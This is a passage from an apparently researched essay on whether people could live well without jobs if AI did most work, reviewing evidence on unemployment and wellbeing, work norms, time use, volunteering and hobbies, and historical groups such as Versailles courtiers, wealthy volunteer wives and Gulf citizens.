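An unemployed man's chance of finding work mattered more to his satisfaction than the regional unemployment rate. At a rate of 10%, the estimates imply that men who thought they could easily find a suitable job were only about 0.1 points less satisfied than men in secure jobs. The 95% of unemployed men who thought it would be difficult or almost impossible were 1.3 points less satisfied. If AI did most work, nearly everyone without a job would have poor prospects of finding one. Whether that still hurt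 them would depend on whether they still wanted a job.

Differences in who stays unemployed may also distort these comparisons. Clark found that the people whose wellbeing fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed. Some people who hate being out of work may also move to places with more jobs, leaving behind those who mind less. The unemployed in a depressed region would then seem more content, even though nobody there had become less ashamed. Following the same people over time removes lasting differences in cheerfulness, but not differences in how much people mind being unemployed. If AI took nearly all jobs, people who hate being out of work could not move somewhere with more jobs.

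Other studies give mixed evidence on whether unemployment is easier to bear when other people are also out of work. Clark and colleagues cite Australian research in which people suffered less from unemployment in regions where it was high, and British research in which suicide among the unemployed was more common where unemployment was low. But another Australian study found that unemployed people felt worse when others in their household also lost their jobs.

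### Places with a stronger work norm

A Swiss vote offers a more direct measure of what people think about joblessness than regional unemployment does. In September 1997, Swiss citizens voted on whether to cut unemployment benefits by 1% to 3%. Because the saving was tiny, *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (Stutzer and Lalive, 2003) treats votes for the cut as a sign of how many people thought it wrong to live off public funds. Cantons with more votes for the cut also had more residents who would not reject the statement that a person who doesn't live off their own income is useless.

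Unemployed people in communities that voted more heavily for the cut were less satisfied with their lives and found jobs faster. The link between the vote and finding a job faster was weaker in larger communities, where neighbours know less about each other, and among people whose mother tongue was not the local language. This suggests that social pressure played a part. One unemployed woman said she had lost many friends, who thought that anybody who wanted to work could find a job.

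Stutzer and Lalive warn that causation may also run the other way, with people coming to disapprove less of joblessness where it has long been common. That would weaken their evidence that the norm speeds up the search for work, but it would support Balwit's argument, which depends on the norm weakening as more people lose their jobs.

Comparisons between countries support this. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment does more harm in more individualistic countries and, according to a meta-analysis of 29 studies, in countries with a stronger work norm. But countries also differ in how well they protect people who lose their jobs. In another study that Chan and colleagues describe, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference to the Europeans, so money probably explains some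 of the difference between countries.

### Losing work together

Balwit relies on two studies of people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Brand, Levy and Gallo (2007), in *Effects of Layoffs and Plant Closings on Depression Among Older Workers*, followed about 4,500 Americans who were 51 to 61 and had jobs in 1992. They expected layoffs to do more harm than plant closings, because an employer who lays off some workers chooses which ones.

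Brand and colleagues counted how many of eight symptoms of depression each person reported, and adjusted for earlier depression, health and education. They had predicted that layoffs would do more harm than closures. This was true for men, who had 0.28 more symptoms after a layoff and 0.21 more after a closure than men who kept their jobs. But women had 0.09 more after a layoff and 0.31 more after a closure. For men and women together, closures did more harm than layoffs.

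Balwit reads the men's result as a sign that shame matters, and admits that the study doesn't explain the women's result well. Even the men's result is weak support, because only 107 men went through a closure and the difference between 0.28 and 0.21 could easily be chance. If the difference is real, closures still did nearly three-quarters as much harm to men as layoffs did, so a sense of personal failure explains only about a quarter of the harm from layoffs.

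Two other studies are no more encouraging. *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, an American study of daily mood, found that layoffs and closures lowered women's mood by similar amounts. *Organizational Downsizing and Depressive Symptoms in the European Recession*, a study of staff cuts in France, Hungary, Sweden and Britain, found no link between the size of the cuts and depressive symptoms, though the researchers had expected one. However, *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review, lists a 2009 study by Salm that used the same American survey as Brand and colleagues and found that closures did not lead to depressive symptoms.

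Balwit's other study, *A Forced Vacation?* (Schieman, Mai and colleagues, 2022), surveyed Canadian employees shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic or as it began, and again in April and May 2020, when lockdowns had closed many businesses. In April, 309 of them were on temporary layoff. On a 1-to-5 distress scale, they scored 0.08 points lower than similar people who were still working. In later interviews, many described the layoff as a break or a vacation, and some said they knew it was not their fault.

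The relief had ended by May, when people on layoff were as distressed as those at work, had more trouble paying for things and felt less in control of their lives. Balwit suggests that money may explain the change, in which case a basic income would have prevented it. Financial strain did account for about 28% of the lost sense of control.

The layoffs also differed from job loss to AI in ways that made them easier to bear. In April, 61% of the people on layoff thought it very likely that they would get their old jobs back, though this fell to 53% by May. Many received government payments or part of their wages. People still at work faced extra demands and the risk of infection, which made staying at home look better. An airline sales representative said she was happy to be laid off after a month of cancelled trips and angry customers. The surveys show that a paid break of a few weeks with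 a job to return to did people no harm, but they don't show what would have happened if the jobs had gone for good.

### What would remain if nobody worked

The work on Jahoda's five benefits gives a rough idea of how large k might be. In Paul and colleagues' figures, loss of money accounted for 31% of the predicted harm of unemployment and loss of status for 26%. If income support replaced all the money and universal joblessness removed the loss of status, loss of the other four benefits, mainly time structure and shared purpose, would still account for 42% of the original harm. That is about three-fifths of the harm not due to money, which is close to the k of 0.75 in the second column of the first table.

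Marienthal came closer to universal joblessness than any German region, and most of its families were still resigned. But the villagers were very poor, and Austrians elsewhere still expected a man to have a job. The Danish study of workplace closures also gives little reason to expect the harm to fade, since job loss raised deaths more where unemployment was high.

The best evidence for a small k is the relief that unemployed people feel around retirement age. Among the European men who passed the early retirement age without drawing a pension, depression fell by about as much as the whole gap between unemployed and employed men at 50, which would imply a small k. The long-term unemployed Germans who retired regained less than a third of what men typically lose with a job, which suggests a larger k. Both groups were near the end of their working lives, so these results may not apply to a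 person of 30, who has many more years to fill.

The model also treats k as fixed, although it may change with the number of people out of work. Clark and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people found it easier to make friends where many others were unemployed. A person at home on a Tuesday would have more company if half the street were at home too, and clubs might open in the daytime. Routine seems less likely to come back by itself, because people would still have to decide what to do with the day.

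### The people who still have jobs

When only some people lose their jobs, those who keep theirs are also harmed. Suppose unemployment rose from 10% to 20% in a German region with 100 men in the labour force. On Clark and colleagues' estimates, the ten men who lost their jobs would each become about one point less satisfied, a total loss of about ten points. The 80 who kept their jobs would lose only 0.17 points each, but nearly 14 in total.

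Fear explains part of this. For each one-point rise in unemployment, the share of employed men who felt secure fell by about 0.75 points. Workers may also feel guilty towards laid-off colleagues, or stay in jobs they would have left in better times. In one study of job cuts that Clark and colleagues cite, workers felt better after learning that they would lose their jobs, presumably because the waiting was over.

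Studies of depression after the 2008 financial crisis found similar effects. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*, a review, describes a survey of workers in four European countries. Compared with people who had lost a job and found another, people who had kept their jobs through layoffs had about twice the odds of depressive symptoms, and unemployed people had nearly three times the odds. In Sweden, according to *Depressive symptoms as a cause and effect of job loss*, women who kept their jobs through staff cuts had about a 60% higher risk of major depression than women whose workplaces made no cuts. Men who kept their jobs through cuts had no clear increase.

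If AI replaced workers in one occupation after another, many people might spend years unsure whether they would lose their jobs and income. Someone who knew that their job would last, or that it would end on a set date with a full pension, would avoid most of the harm of this uncertainty.

### How fast could the norm change?

Norms can be slow to change when joblessness rises. Swiss unemployment rose from 0.5% in 1990 to 4.5% in 1993, after a long period with almost none. In 1997, a former vice-president of the labour ministry claimed that at least two-thirds of the unemployed were addicts, alcoholics or work-shy, and nearly half of voters supported a cut in benefits. German men had longer to get used to higher rates, but the gap between employed and unemployed men was still about 1.3 points where a fifth of the workforce was unemployed.

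This doesn't show that the norm would survive if nine people in ten had no job. In the model, shame falls steadily as joblessness spreads, but in reality it might hardly change until most people were out of work and then collapse. In that case, we could learn little about the world Balwit describes from regions with 20% unemployment. They would still be a good guide to the years before it, which have barely begun, with US unemployment at 4.0%. Chan and colleagues also expect the work norm to persist in the short term, and for as long as job loss remains uneven.

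National unemployment may matter less than unemployment among the people someone knows. Clark found that unemployment tended to hurt people less if their partner was also jobless. Similarly, a translator whose friends were mostly translators might feel less ashamed if they all lost their work together, even in a country where most people had jobs. But her parents and neighbours might still expect her to find other work.

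Once the norm of having a job begins to weaken, it may weaken faster, because some people stay in jobs partly to avoid disapproval. With $150,000 of income support, Omar would quit a job he likes if a machine made it feel less meaningful, and he might also quit if having a job no longer won him approval. His friends would then know one more person without a job, which could weaken the norm further. People who quit for this reason would be choosing leisure, even if the earlier job losses were involuntary.

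How quickly people stop disapproving may also depend on who pays for the income support. The norm that Stutzer and Lalive measured is about living off others. Among the Swiss who voted for the cut, a quarter told pollsters that the unemployed cost too much or took advantage of society, or that the state should push them back to work. An accountant whose basic income came from taxes on plumbers' wages would face the same complaint, and the plumbers would pay more as more accountants lost their jobs. If the money came from taxes on machines or from shares that everyone owned, the plumbers would have less reason to complain.

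## Can unpaid pursuits take the place of a job?

Even if most people had no job and nobody disapproved, they would still have to decide how to spend their days. Balwit and other hopeful writers expect people to choose sport, study, art, and time with family and friends. Like a job, these pursuits can provide company, routine and a reason to get up. But people without jobs today spend most of their extra time on television, sleep and housework, and very little on study or volunteering.

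### Where the hours go

*The Lot of the Unemployed* (Krueger and Mueller, 2010) compares the time diaries of employed and unemployed people aged 20 to 54 in 14 countries between 1991 and 2006. The table gives minutes per day, averaged over the whole week.

| Activity | US, employed | US, unemployed | Western Europe, employed | Western Europe, unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 325 | 10 | 312 | 17 |
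| Sleep | 496 | 555 | 490 | 530 |
| Television | 123 | 204 | 97 | 151 |
| Other leisure and socialising | 95 | 148 | 112 | 172 |
| Housework and care for others | 130 | 219 | 134 | 207 |
| Childcare (part of the row above) | 31 | 46 | 22 | 28 |
| Sport | 18 | 19 | 23 | 37 |
| Education | 11 | 23 | 7 | 24 |
| Voluntary, religious and civic activities | 13 | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| Looking for work | 1 | 32 | 0 | 12 |

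Unemployed Americans did about five and a quarter hours less paid work a day than employed ones. They spent 89 minutes of that time on housework and care, 81 on television, 59 on sleep, 53 on other leisure and socialising, 5 on voluntary, religious and civic activities, and 1 on sport. In total, they watched television for almost a quarter of their waking hours.

Women and men used the time differently. Unemployed American women spent 67 minutes a day on childcare, compared with 40 for employed women. Unemployed men spent 23 minutes, only one minute more than employed men.

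Krueger and Mueller warn that people who dislike work may be more likely to be unemployed, so employed and unemployed people may differ in other ways too. In *Time use during the great recession* (2013), Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis instead studied how Americans' use of time changed as working hours fell. For every ten hours of lost work, people spent about five more hours on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about three more on housework. In an earlier version of the research, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *How Did Time Use Change in the Recession* (2012), health care, education and civic activities together took up about 12% of the lost work hours.

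Neither study gives a separate figure for reading. Americans aged 15 and over, with and without jobs, read for an average of 16 minutes a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). A television trade body's analysis of the same survey, reported in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026), puts video at 2 hours 37 minutes a day. Free time alone does not seem to make people read more. In Marienthal, loans from the workers' library fell by half after the factory closed.

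These diaries may still be a poor guide to a rich society without jobs. Most of the unemployed people wanted a job, many were short of money, and their friends were at work during the week. The unemployed spent over 10% more time socialising at weekends, possibly because friends with jobs were easier to meet then. If those friends were also free on weekdays, they might see more of each other.

Organisations also affect how people use their time. Unemployed people in Finland and Sweden spent 45 minutes a day on education, about twice as much as unemployed Americans, mostly because some were students or trainees. The rest spent only about 12 minutes. People may study more when somebody runs a course, and a basic income would not by itself create courses.

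### When leisure gets better

Free time can also become more attractive. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, asked whether better computer entertainment draws young Americans away from work. Men aged 21 to 30 worked 1.8 hours a week less in 2014–17 than in 2004–07, and spent 2.7 hours more on computers for fun. Games accounted for 1.8 of those hours. (The diaries do not distinguish video games from board games, but a Scrabble boom seems unlikely.)

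Young men with more free time would have played more even if games had stayed the same. To allow for this, the researchers used differences between states and industries to estimate how much computer time people add when their total leisure grows. By that estimate, extra leisure alone would have raised young men's computer time by 22%. It rose by 60%, and the researchers attribute the difference to better games and devices. They calculate that this improvement reduced young men's working hours by about 2%, nearly half of the total fall.

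Some young men therefore seem to have chosen to work a little less because their free time had become more enjoyable. This is chosen leisure as the hopeful writers mean it, and AI might increase it by making entertainment even better.

Jobless young men play video games more than most people. In an earlier draft of the paper, they averaged 520 hours a year of recreational computing, or ten hours a week, three-fifths of it on games. But the Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* reports that while their gaming rose by 2.5 hours a week between 2004–07 and 2012–15, their job hunting and study rose by 4.7 hours. Their total leisure fell, so games mainly replaced other leisure.

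### Can people have too much free time?

Balwit relies partly on *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021), which reports two surveys covering 35,375 Americans in total and two experiments. In the survey that used time diaries, wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and fell beyond about five hours. This pattern does not show that free time caused the drop, because people with that much of it may be ill, lonely or out of work.

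In the first experiment, the researchers asked people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time every day for at least six months. They assigned the amounts at random, so differences between the people cannot explain the results. People expected to be happiest with three and a half hours, to feel stressed with 15 minutes and to feel unproductive with seven hours. In the second experiment, some people imagined spending the time productively, for example on exercise or hobbies, and others imagined watching television or using a computer. Seven hours seemed worse than three and a half only to those who imagined unproductive activities.

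Balwit concludes that people's happiness without jobs will depend on how they use their time, not on how much of it they have. The experiments are consistent with this, but no participant had seven free hours a day for six months. The participants reported how they expected to feel, and Balwit herself calls this imagination task "somewhat less reliable seeming".

More than five hours of leisure a day is not too much for some people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025), Americans aged 65 to 74 had 6.5 hours a day and those aged 75 and over had 7.6, yet Americans over 60 rate their lives about as highly as the national average. Older people may mind being unproductive less than younger people do, because people don't expect them to be productive.

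People's activities also affect how absorbed they are. For *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre had 78 working adults carry pagers for a week. Whenever the pager went off, the workers recorded how challenging their activity was, how much skill they were using and how they felt. Csikszentmihalyi called the state in which both challenge and skill are high "flow". The workers were in flow far more often at work than in their free time, and they generally felt better in flow. But they were more motivated during leisure than at work.

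People may therefore avoid activities that absorb them, because starting one takes effort and watching television does not. If so, they might give up a job for leisure they find less satisfying, which is the kind of mistake Korinek and Juelfs describe. But everyone in the study had a job. Someone who has worked eight hours may only want to rest, and might choose something harder if they had the whole day free.

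The sociologist Robert Stebbins distinguished casual leisure, such as watching television, napping or chatting, from serious leisure. Casual leisure is enjoyable at once and takes little training. Serious leisure is an amateur pursuit, hobby or volunteer role in which people build up skills over years, as amateur astronomers and barbershop singers do. They put up with boredom, stage fright and failure, and in return they gain an ability, a group of fellow enthusiasts and an identity. Serious leisure is much more like a job, but the diaries suggest that most people who lose a job gain mainly casual leisure.

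### Volunteering, hobbies and care

Chan and colleagues report that volunteering improves older people's life satisfaction, sense of purpose and health. The benefits appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two hours. They are greater for people who do varied tasks or feel appreciated. Chan and colleagues infer that people may need much less organised activity than a full-time job provides.

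Most of this evidence is observational, which makes volunteering look better than it is because healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 40 of 100 retirees are healthy and rate their lives at 8, while the other 60 are ill and rate theirs at 6. Half of the healthy retirees and a tenth of the ill ones volunteer. The volunteers will average about 7.5 and the others about 6.5, even if volunteering has no effect on how people rate their lives. Researchers adjust for health, but never perfectly.

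*Is volunteering a public health intervention?* (Jenkinson and colleagues, 2013), a review that Chan and colleagues cite, found that studies following people over time linked volunteering to less depression, greater life satisfaction and a 22% lower risk of death. Experiments did not confirm these benefits, but there were too few of them to show that volunteering has no effect.

One source for the claim about small amounts of volunteering is a trial by Jongenelis and colleagues (2022), who assigned some retired people to volunteer. But the paper's title describes its results as "longitudinal associations". Some people assigned to volunteer may not do so, and others may start without being asked. Comparing people by whether they actually volunteered loses the benefit of randomisation, because those who choose to volunteer may already differ from those who don't.

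In *Is volunteering rewarding in itself?*, Meier and Stutzer studied East Germany after its collapse, when many of the organisations through which people had volunteered disappeared. People who lost the chance to volunteer became less satisfied than people whose volunteering had not changed. This is better evidence of volunteering's effect than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else, although much else was changing in East Germans' lives.

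Even if one or two hours of volunteering a week does retirees good, it may not be enough to replace a job. The studies compared retirees who volunteered with retirees who did not, rather than with people in paid work, so they show only that volunteering may improve life in retirement. Unemployed Americans in Krueger and Mueller's diaries already spent an average of about two hours a week on voluntary, religious and civic activities, yet unemployed people are much less satisfied than people with jobs. A minority may account for most of those hours, so volunteering may still have helped the people who did it.

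There is similar evidence for hobbies. Mak and colleagues (2023), in *Hobby engagement and mental wellbeing*, studied people aged 65 and over in 16 countries. Those with a hobby had fewer symptoms of depression and were happier and more satisfied with their lives, with similar results across the countries. The study compared the same people over time, so a naturally cheerful temperament cannot explain the result. But depression may also cause people to give up their hobbies. Chan and colleagues add that physical hobbies seem to help most and that taking part in the arts is associated with better cognitive function, which matters if people lose mental skills when they stop working.

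The effects of caring for others depend on how much care a person gives. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health. Those who are a grandchild's main carer, which can be full-time work, tend to be more stressed and less happy, and studies in the United States and China found that grandfathers are affected more than grandmothers. Part of the difference may come from choice, since people usually babysit because they want to, but often become a child's main carer because the parents cannot cope.

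### Jahoda's five benefits without a job

Unpaid pursuits replace some of Jahoda's five latent functions of work better than others.

A job structures people's time because they have to turn up. A choir preparing for a concert, a degree course or a small child can also impose a timetable, but a hobby such as building a model railway at home does not. Two hours of volunteering structures only one afternoon a week, so people would probably need several commitments to replace the structure of a job, and they would have to keep them up without the threat of losing their pay.

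Social contact may be the easiest benefit of a job to replace. Chan and colleagues cite European studies in which unemployed people saw their friends and family at least as often as others did, and were sometimes among the most sociable. They took part less in clubs and expensive outings, mainly because they were short of money, which income support would help with. Some avoided other people out of shame, and many mixed mostly with others who had no job. Free time does not guarantee company, though. Stevenson reports that Americans' time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, with most of the drop coming before the pandemic.

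People can get shared purpose from volunteering and care, perhaps more than from many jobs. Stevenson describes a Japanese survey that linked volunteering to *ikigai*, or a sense of purpose, although people with a strong sense of purpose may also volunteer more. But AI could undermine this benefit, as it does for paid work in Gans's account. A volunteer who sorts tins at a food bank may feel less useful once a robot could sort them. Someone who reads to a lonely neighbour is less likely to feel this way, at least if the neighbour wants a person to do it.

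Status is harder to replace. Rich families have long gained standing from charity work, but they had standing already. An amateur astronomer may earn respect from other astronomers and still have no good answer when a stranger asks what she does. Sport and games give status mainly to those who win, while almost any job earns some respect. Status accounted for about a quarter of the predicted harm of unemployment in Paul and colleagues' figures, so this is a serious gap unless the social expectation to work weakens.

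Almost any pursuit provides regular activity, even if it provides little else. But a lack of regular activity accounted for only 3% of the predicted harm of unemployment, so keeping busy is not enough to replace a job.

Someone could cover most of the list by combining pursuits. A retired nurse who coaches a youth football team, looks after a grandson on Wednesdays and sings in a choir has structure, company, purpose and a modest standing in her town. She also has the energy, confidence and contacts to arrange this, which many people who have just lost a job lack.

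### Games and achievement

The philosopher John Danaher goes further, arguing that people could do better outside work than in it. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) quotes and disputes a 2017 paper in which Danaher says that excellence, social contribution, community and status are available in leisure and voluntary activities. He thinks people mostly do not seek them there, because they have to spend their time on economically productive work. He considers work harmful on balance, partly because of its hierarchies and the limited freedom it gives workers.

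The time diaries are some evidence against Danaher's explanation, because unemployed people spent only a few more minutes on voluntary activities than employed people did, even though they had no job to fill the day. Danaher could reply that they were poor, ashamed and busy looking for a job, and that people with a secure income would behave differently. The American basic income trial gives that reply little support, since recipients did not spend noticeably more time on self-improvement. However, they had only a little extra free time and knew the payments would end.

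Danaher also takes seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people at unpaid pursuits as well as paid ones. He and Sven Nyholm have written about an "achievement gap" that opens when machines do the crucial part of a task and the person can no longer take credit for the result. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he suggests that games could still provide achievement. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but would not pick it up and drop it in. A robot that never misses is therefore no threat to golf, because golfers play to overcome the obstacles.

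Chess supports this argument. Computers have beaten the world's best players since the late 1990s, and people still play, study and watch chess. Games can also make people depend on each other. A goalkeeper's team needs her, and no machine can take her place, because the rules require a person. A Sunday league team therefore still needs its players, whereas Gans's hospital interpreter is no longer needed once a machine can interpret as well as she does.

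However, achievement at work usually involves doing something difficult that also matters to people outside the task. A surgeon who saves a patient does both, whereas a chess player who finds a brilliant move has only done something difficult. Games could therefore replace much of the satisfaction of skill, but less of the satisfaction of being useful. Many workers today get neither from their jobs, and a warehouse picker might find more achievement in a game than in her work. A surgeon or teacher would probably lose more by exchanging work for games.

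### Doing what others do better

Balwit's reasons for doing things that others do better cover some of what games lack. She does ballet for enjoyment, counsels friends for the sake of those relationships, and writes partly to improve herself. An AI researcher told her that he was preparing for a world with more capable AI by taking up jiu-jitsu and surfing, though he is not particularly good at either.

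An enjoyable hobby can make a day pleasant, but unemployed people's days are already about as pleasant as those of people with jobs, and it is unclear how much the hobby would improve their view of their lives as a whole. Doing things for people one loves seems a stronger reason for unpaid pursuits, because even a better counsellor could not become an old friend to Balwit's friends. But most people have only a few close friends, who do not need advice every day, and people with no family or friends nearby would have few chances to do this.

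Self-improvement does not depend on anyone else, and AI could be a patient teacher. But its appeal may depend on already having a secure place in the world. Balwit and the researcher practised their hobbies while holding impressive jobs, so they could be bad at ballet or surfing without anyone doubting their abilities. Someone who has lost the work they were good at may find it harder to enjoy being a beginner.

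### People caught in the transition

Scripter grants that people could in principle live meaningful lives without jobs, and that a generation that grew up without them might not miss them. But he argues that this offers little comfort to people who lose their jobs while society is still built around work.

Society gives jobs much of their importance. Paid work is the usual way to contribute to the common good, and people without it come to see themselves as losers or freeloaders. Playing in an orchestra without pay may be as valuable as processing tax returns, but it won't change how others see a man who used to do that job.

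Second, people come to care about particular things over many years. A designer who trained for a decade and thinks of herself as a designer cannot simply decide to care as much about music or sport, and may lack the skill to enjoy them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, because good pursuits may exist but not be open to someone with her history. He expects AI to make the problem worse by acting fast and on a large scale. If self-driving lorries replaced truckers within a few years, each driver would lose a way of life, along with the occupation in which he might have found it again. New jobs would not necessarily help, since a trucker may not see himself in them.

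Scripter's first argument fits the evidence on the work norm, but it will weaken if joblessness spreads and people stop disapproving of it. His second argument does not depend on what others think. If it is right, people who identify most strongly with their work will lose the most when they lose their jobs. Retirement is a partial test of this. The retirees in Wang's study whose wellbeing fell had often lost an identity and a status, as Scripter would expect. But they recovered, so people can apparently build a new life after a career, at least when they know in advance that the career will end.

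Homemakers and their daughters are a less comforting precedent for life without jobs. Stevenson describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners made much of a housewife's skilled work unnecessary. Standards rose at first, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, but many felt that the work no longer had much point. In 1963 Betty Friedan called this unhappiness "the problem that has no name". She wanted women to find new purpose in education, civic life, creative work and, for many, paid jobs. Women's participation in the labour force rose from under a third to about 60% by the end of the century. Many women turned to paid work when machines took over their unpaid work, but people who lose paid work to AI may not have that option.

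Scripter accepts that some people would adapt easily, but he doesn't estimate how many could not. His argument suggests that people with no serious pursuit outside work would be the least able to adapt. A trucker who has coached a boxing club for ten years already cares about something besides driving, and losing his job would give him more time for it. One who has worked 60 hours a week since he was 20 would have to start from nothing just after losing his job. Shorter working hours before jobs disappear would give people like him time to find a pursuit while they still had colleagues, pay and an answer when asked what they do.

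## How have groups without paid work lived?

Groups as different as European courtiers, rich American wives, ultra-Orthodox scholars in Israel and mothers at home have lived without paid work for years or generations. Most of their members knew in advance what such a life involved, whereas many of the people who lose jobs to AI will have built their lives around working. We also include citizens of the Gulf states, many of whom have jobs, because their governments used those jobs partly as a form of welfare. We can compare the groups by who paid for them, how they spent their days, what earned them respect and how well they lived.

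In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Collier draws a general argument from such groups. She thinks people can clearly live meaningful lives without jobs, since most people in history did not look to work for meaning, but that they need the respect of their peers. In a modern economy, people can earn that respect by doing a job well, whoever their parents are. She expects that without jobs, respect would come mainly from belonging to a family, class or circle of friends. Each member's behaviour would then reflect on all the others, so they would watch each other closely and become wary of outsiders. She fears this would make life after work closed and conformist.

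### Courtiers at Versailles

Collier's first example is the court nobility of the 17th and 18th centuries, who lived off their land and lucrative posts they got through connections. Saint-Simon, in *The Court of Louis XIV*, describes their days from his own years at Versailles. Louis XIV kept nearly all the great nobles off his councils, because he could send a minister of humble birth back to obscurity but could not take away a duke's rank. He still expected them at court, where they attended him when he got up, ate, walked in the gardens and went to bed, and he noticed who was missing. If somebody asked him for a favour for a noble who seldom came, he would reply, "I do not know him."

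The courtiers competed for honours that cost the king almost nothing. Each night he named one of them to hold his candlestick as he went to bed. Saint-Simon thought the king invented such distinctions because he had too few real favours to keep everybody anxious to please him. Collier describes Saint-Simon himself spending years on disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. She finds the same preoccupation with favour and gossip at the Russian court in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was far more open-minded than he was.

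The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose *The Court Society* Collier draws on, thought this etiquette helped teach self-control to warriors who used to stab each other. Collier therefore doesn't think Versailles shows how people naturally live without work. The courtiers had inherited centuries of feudal ranks and ceremonies, and she thinks our society would start from a much saner place.

In *The Kingdom of Politesse*, Lilti argues that the Paris salons, where nobles entertained writers at home, were mainly places of elite leisure, even though they seem a better fit for Balwit's picture of aristocrats who filled their days with letters, art and philosophy. One hostess, Madame du Deffand, listed about a hundred guests for 1779, and almost all belonged to the highest nobility. Only four were scientists or writers, and two of those came once each to read from their work. Guests had to be witty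 and pay compliments, and they were not supposed to contradict each other. In an anecdote that Lilti retells, a doctor at her salon greeted three people with elaborate courtesies but gave only a plain hello to the famous mathematician d'Alembert, who had been admitted for his achievements but was not treated as an equal.

Russo, reviewing Lilti's book *The World of the Salons*, objects that he relies heavily on anecdotes, satire and the novels of Proust, who wrote more than a century later. She also cites the historian Edward Gibbon, who arrived in Paris with one published book and some letters of introduction and found its houses easier to enter than London's. Salons may therefore have been more open than Lilti allows. But Russo's own description of an evening at a salon puts a good dinner first, followed by gambling, music, private theatricals, an occasional poetry reading and a great deal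 of gossip.

Nobody can say how satisfied these people were. Saint-Simon was disappointed and despised the king, and nobles who were content on their estates had less reason to write about the court.

### Rich wives and compulsory volunteering

Ostrander interviewed wealthy women in one part of the United States for *Women of the Upper Class* (1984). Collier considers the book the best modern study of people who live mainly through their relationships. Only one of the women had a job, and none had grown up expecting to have one. Their husbands all had jobs, even if only managing the family's money.

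They entertained, belonged to the same exclusive clubs and tried to make sure that their children married suitably. But they spent most of their time volunteering. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony, hospitals and charities, where they mainly raised money from other rich people they knew. Some enjoyed having more responsibility than any employer would have given them. About a third disliked the work but did it anyway. One woman explained, "If you're brought up this way, you just do it." Another let slip that she got satisfaction from the "illusion of being useful".

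Studies of volunteering find that it does the most good when people feel appreciated. These women had not chosen their activity, and many had not chosen to volunteer at all. Ostrander thought that volunteering served partly to set them apart from other people, and many of them did not want paid managers or the charities' clients to have much say. Even rich people found it hard to join their circle. A woman from an equally grand family in another city still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into one of the local families.

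On the whole they liked their lives, and Collier concluded that theirs was not a bad life, "just a small one". Ostrander was less positive, concluding that the women had economic and social power but were subservient to their husbands and to the duty of raising children. More recently, *A gendered ethnography of elites* described women in very wealthy families who also worked hard without pay, running the home and investing heavily in their children's futures, which helped their families stay rich.

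The women's wish to justify themselves probably came from the working society around them. Collier quotes the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in the 19th century that a rich American would lose his reputation if he lived only for pleasure. A society without jobs might not make people feel guilty about idleness or push them into volunteering.

### Men with jobs that brought no respect

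Collier's third group, working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End, had jobs. The sociologist Herbert Gans (not the economist Joshua Gans) lived among them in 1957 and 1958. Most of the men did unskilled or semi-skilled work that they could easily lose, and they thought little about their jobs. West Enders' lives centred on evenings with siblings, cousins, in-laws and a few childhood friends. They talked, mostly gossiping, and the men sometimes gambled.

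West Enders earned respect by talking well, being loyal and behaving as the group expected. Boys who did too well at school or wanted an office job could face merciless bullying. One family that moved to a slightly better-off town said that people no longer visited "because they think we're rich". When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

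Collier uses the West Enders to distinguish having a job from gaining respect through it. Their jobs brought in money but no standing, and their world was about as closed as the courtiers'. If she is right, a government job guarantee would not protect people from such a closed world unless others respected the work.

But the West Enders were also poor. Gans thought their distrust of outsiders was mostly a sensible response to exploitative bosses, corrupt politicians and institutions run by hostile groups, and he saw it fading as conditions improved. People who wanted an office career and a house in the suburbs had already left, so those who stayed probably cared more about fitting in. Poverty and these departures could explain much of their conformity, and a rich country without jobs need not have either.

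Collier has better evidence that ordinary jobs can earn people respect. She cites Pew surveys in which about 85% of Americans are at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss collected accounts from people returning to work after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and most were hugely relieved. In oral histories from the late 1930s, elderly Americans gave work as much prominence as family and community. They valued doing a job well and being recognised for it, whether or not the work was a vocation.

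Jobs can also humiliate people. In the early 1970s, the broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed workers in Chicago, from farm labourers to advertising executives, who complained of being treated like robots. They minded being condescended to and spied on more than they minded repetitive work. So although some people would lose a source of respect if their jobs vanished, others would no longer be treated with contempt at work.

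### Citizens of the Gulf states

Barnett and colleagues present Qatar as a glimpse of life after automation. By their figures, it has about 16 migrant workers for each Qatari worker. The comparison supports the claim that a small group can live well on other people's labour, but not that its members do well without working, because those Qataris have jobs themselves.

Many Gulf citizens work for the state. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of the national labour force in most Gulf countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. Across Arab countries, public employees say they are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees, which researchers attribute to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. This is encouraging for proposals to guarantee everyone a job, though the higher pay may account for much of the difference.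 The comparison doesn't show how citizens without jobs would feel, because it includes only people who work.

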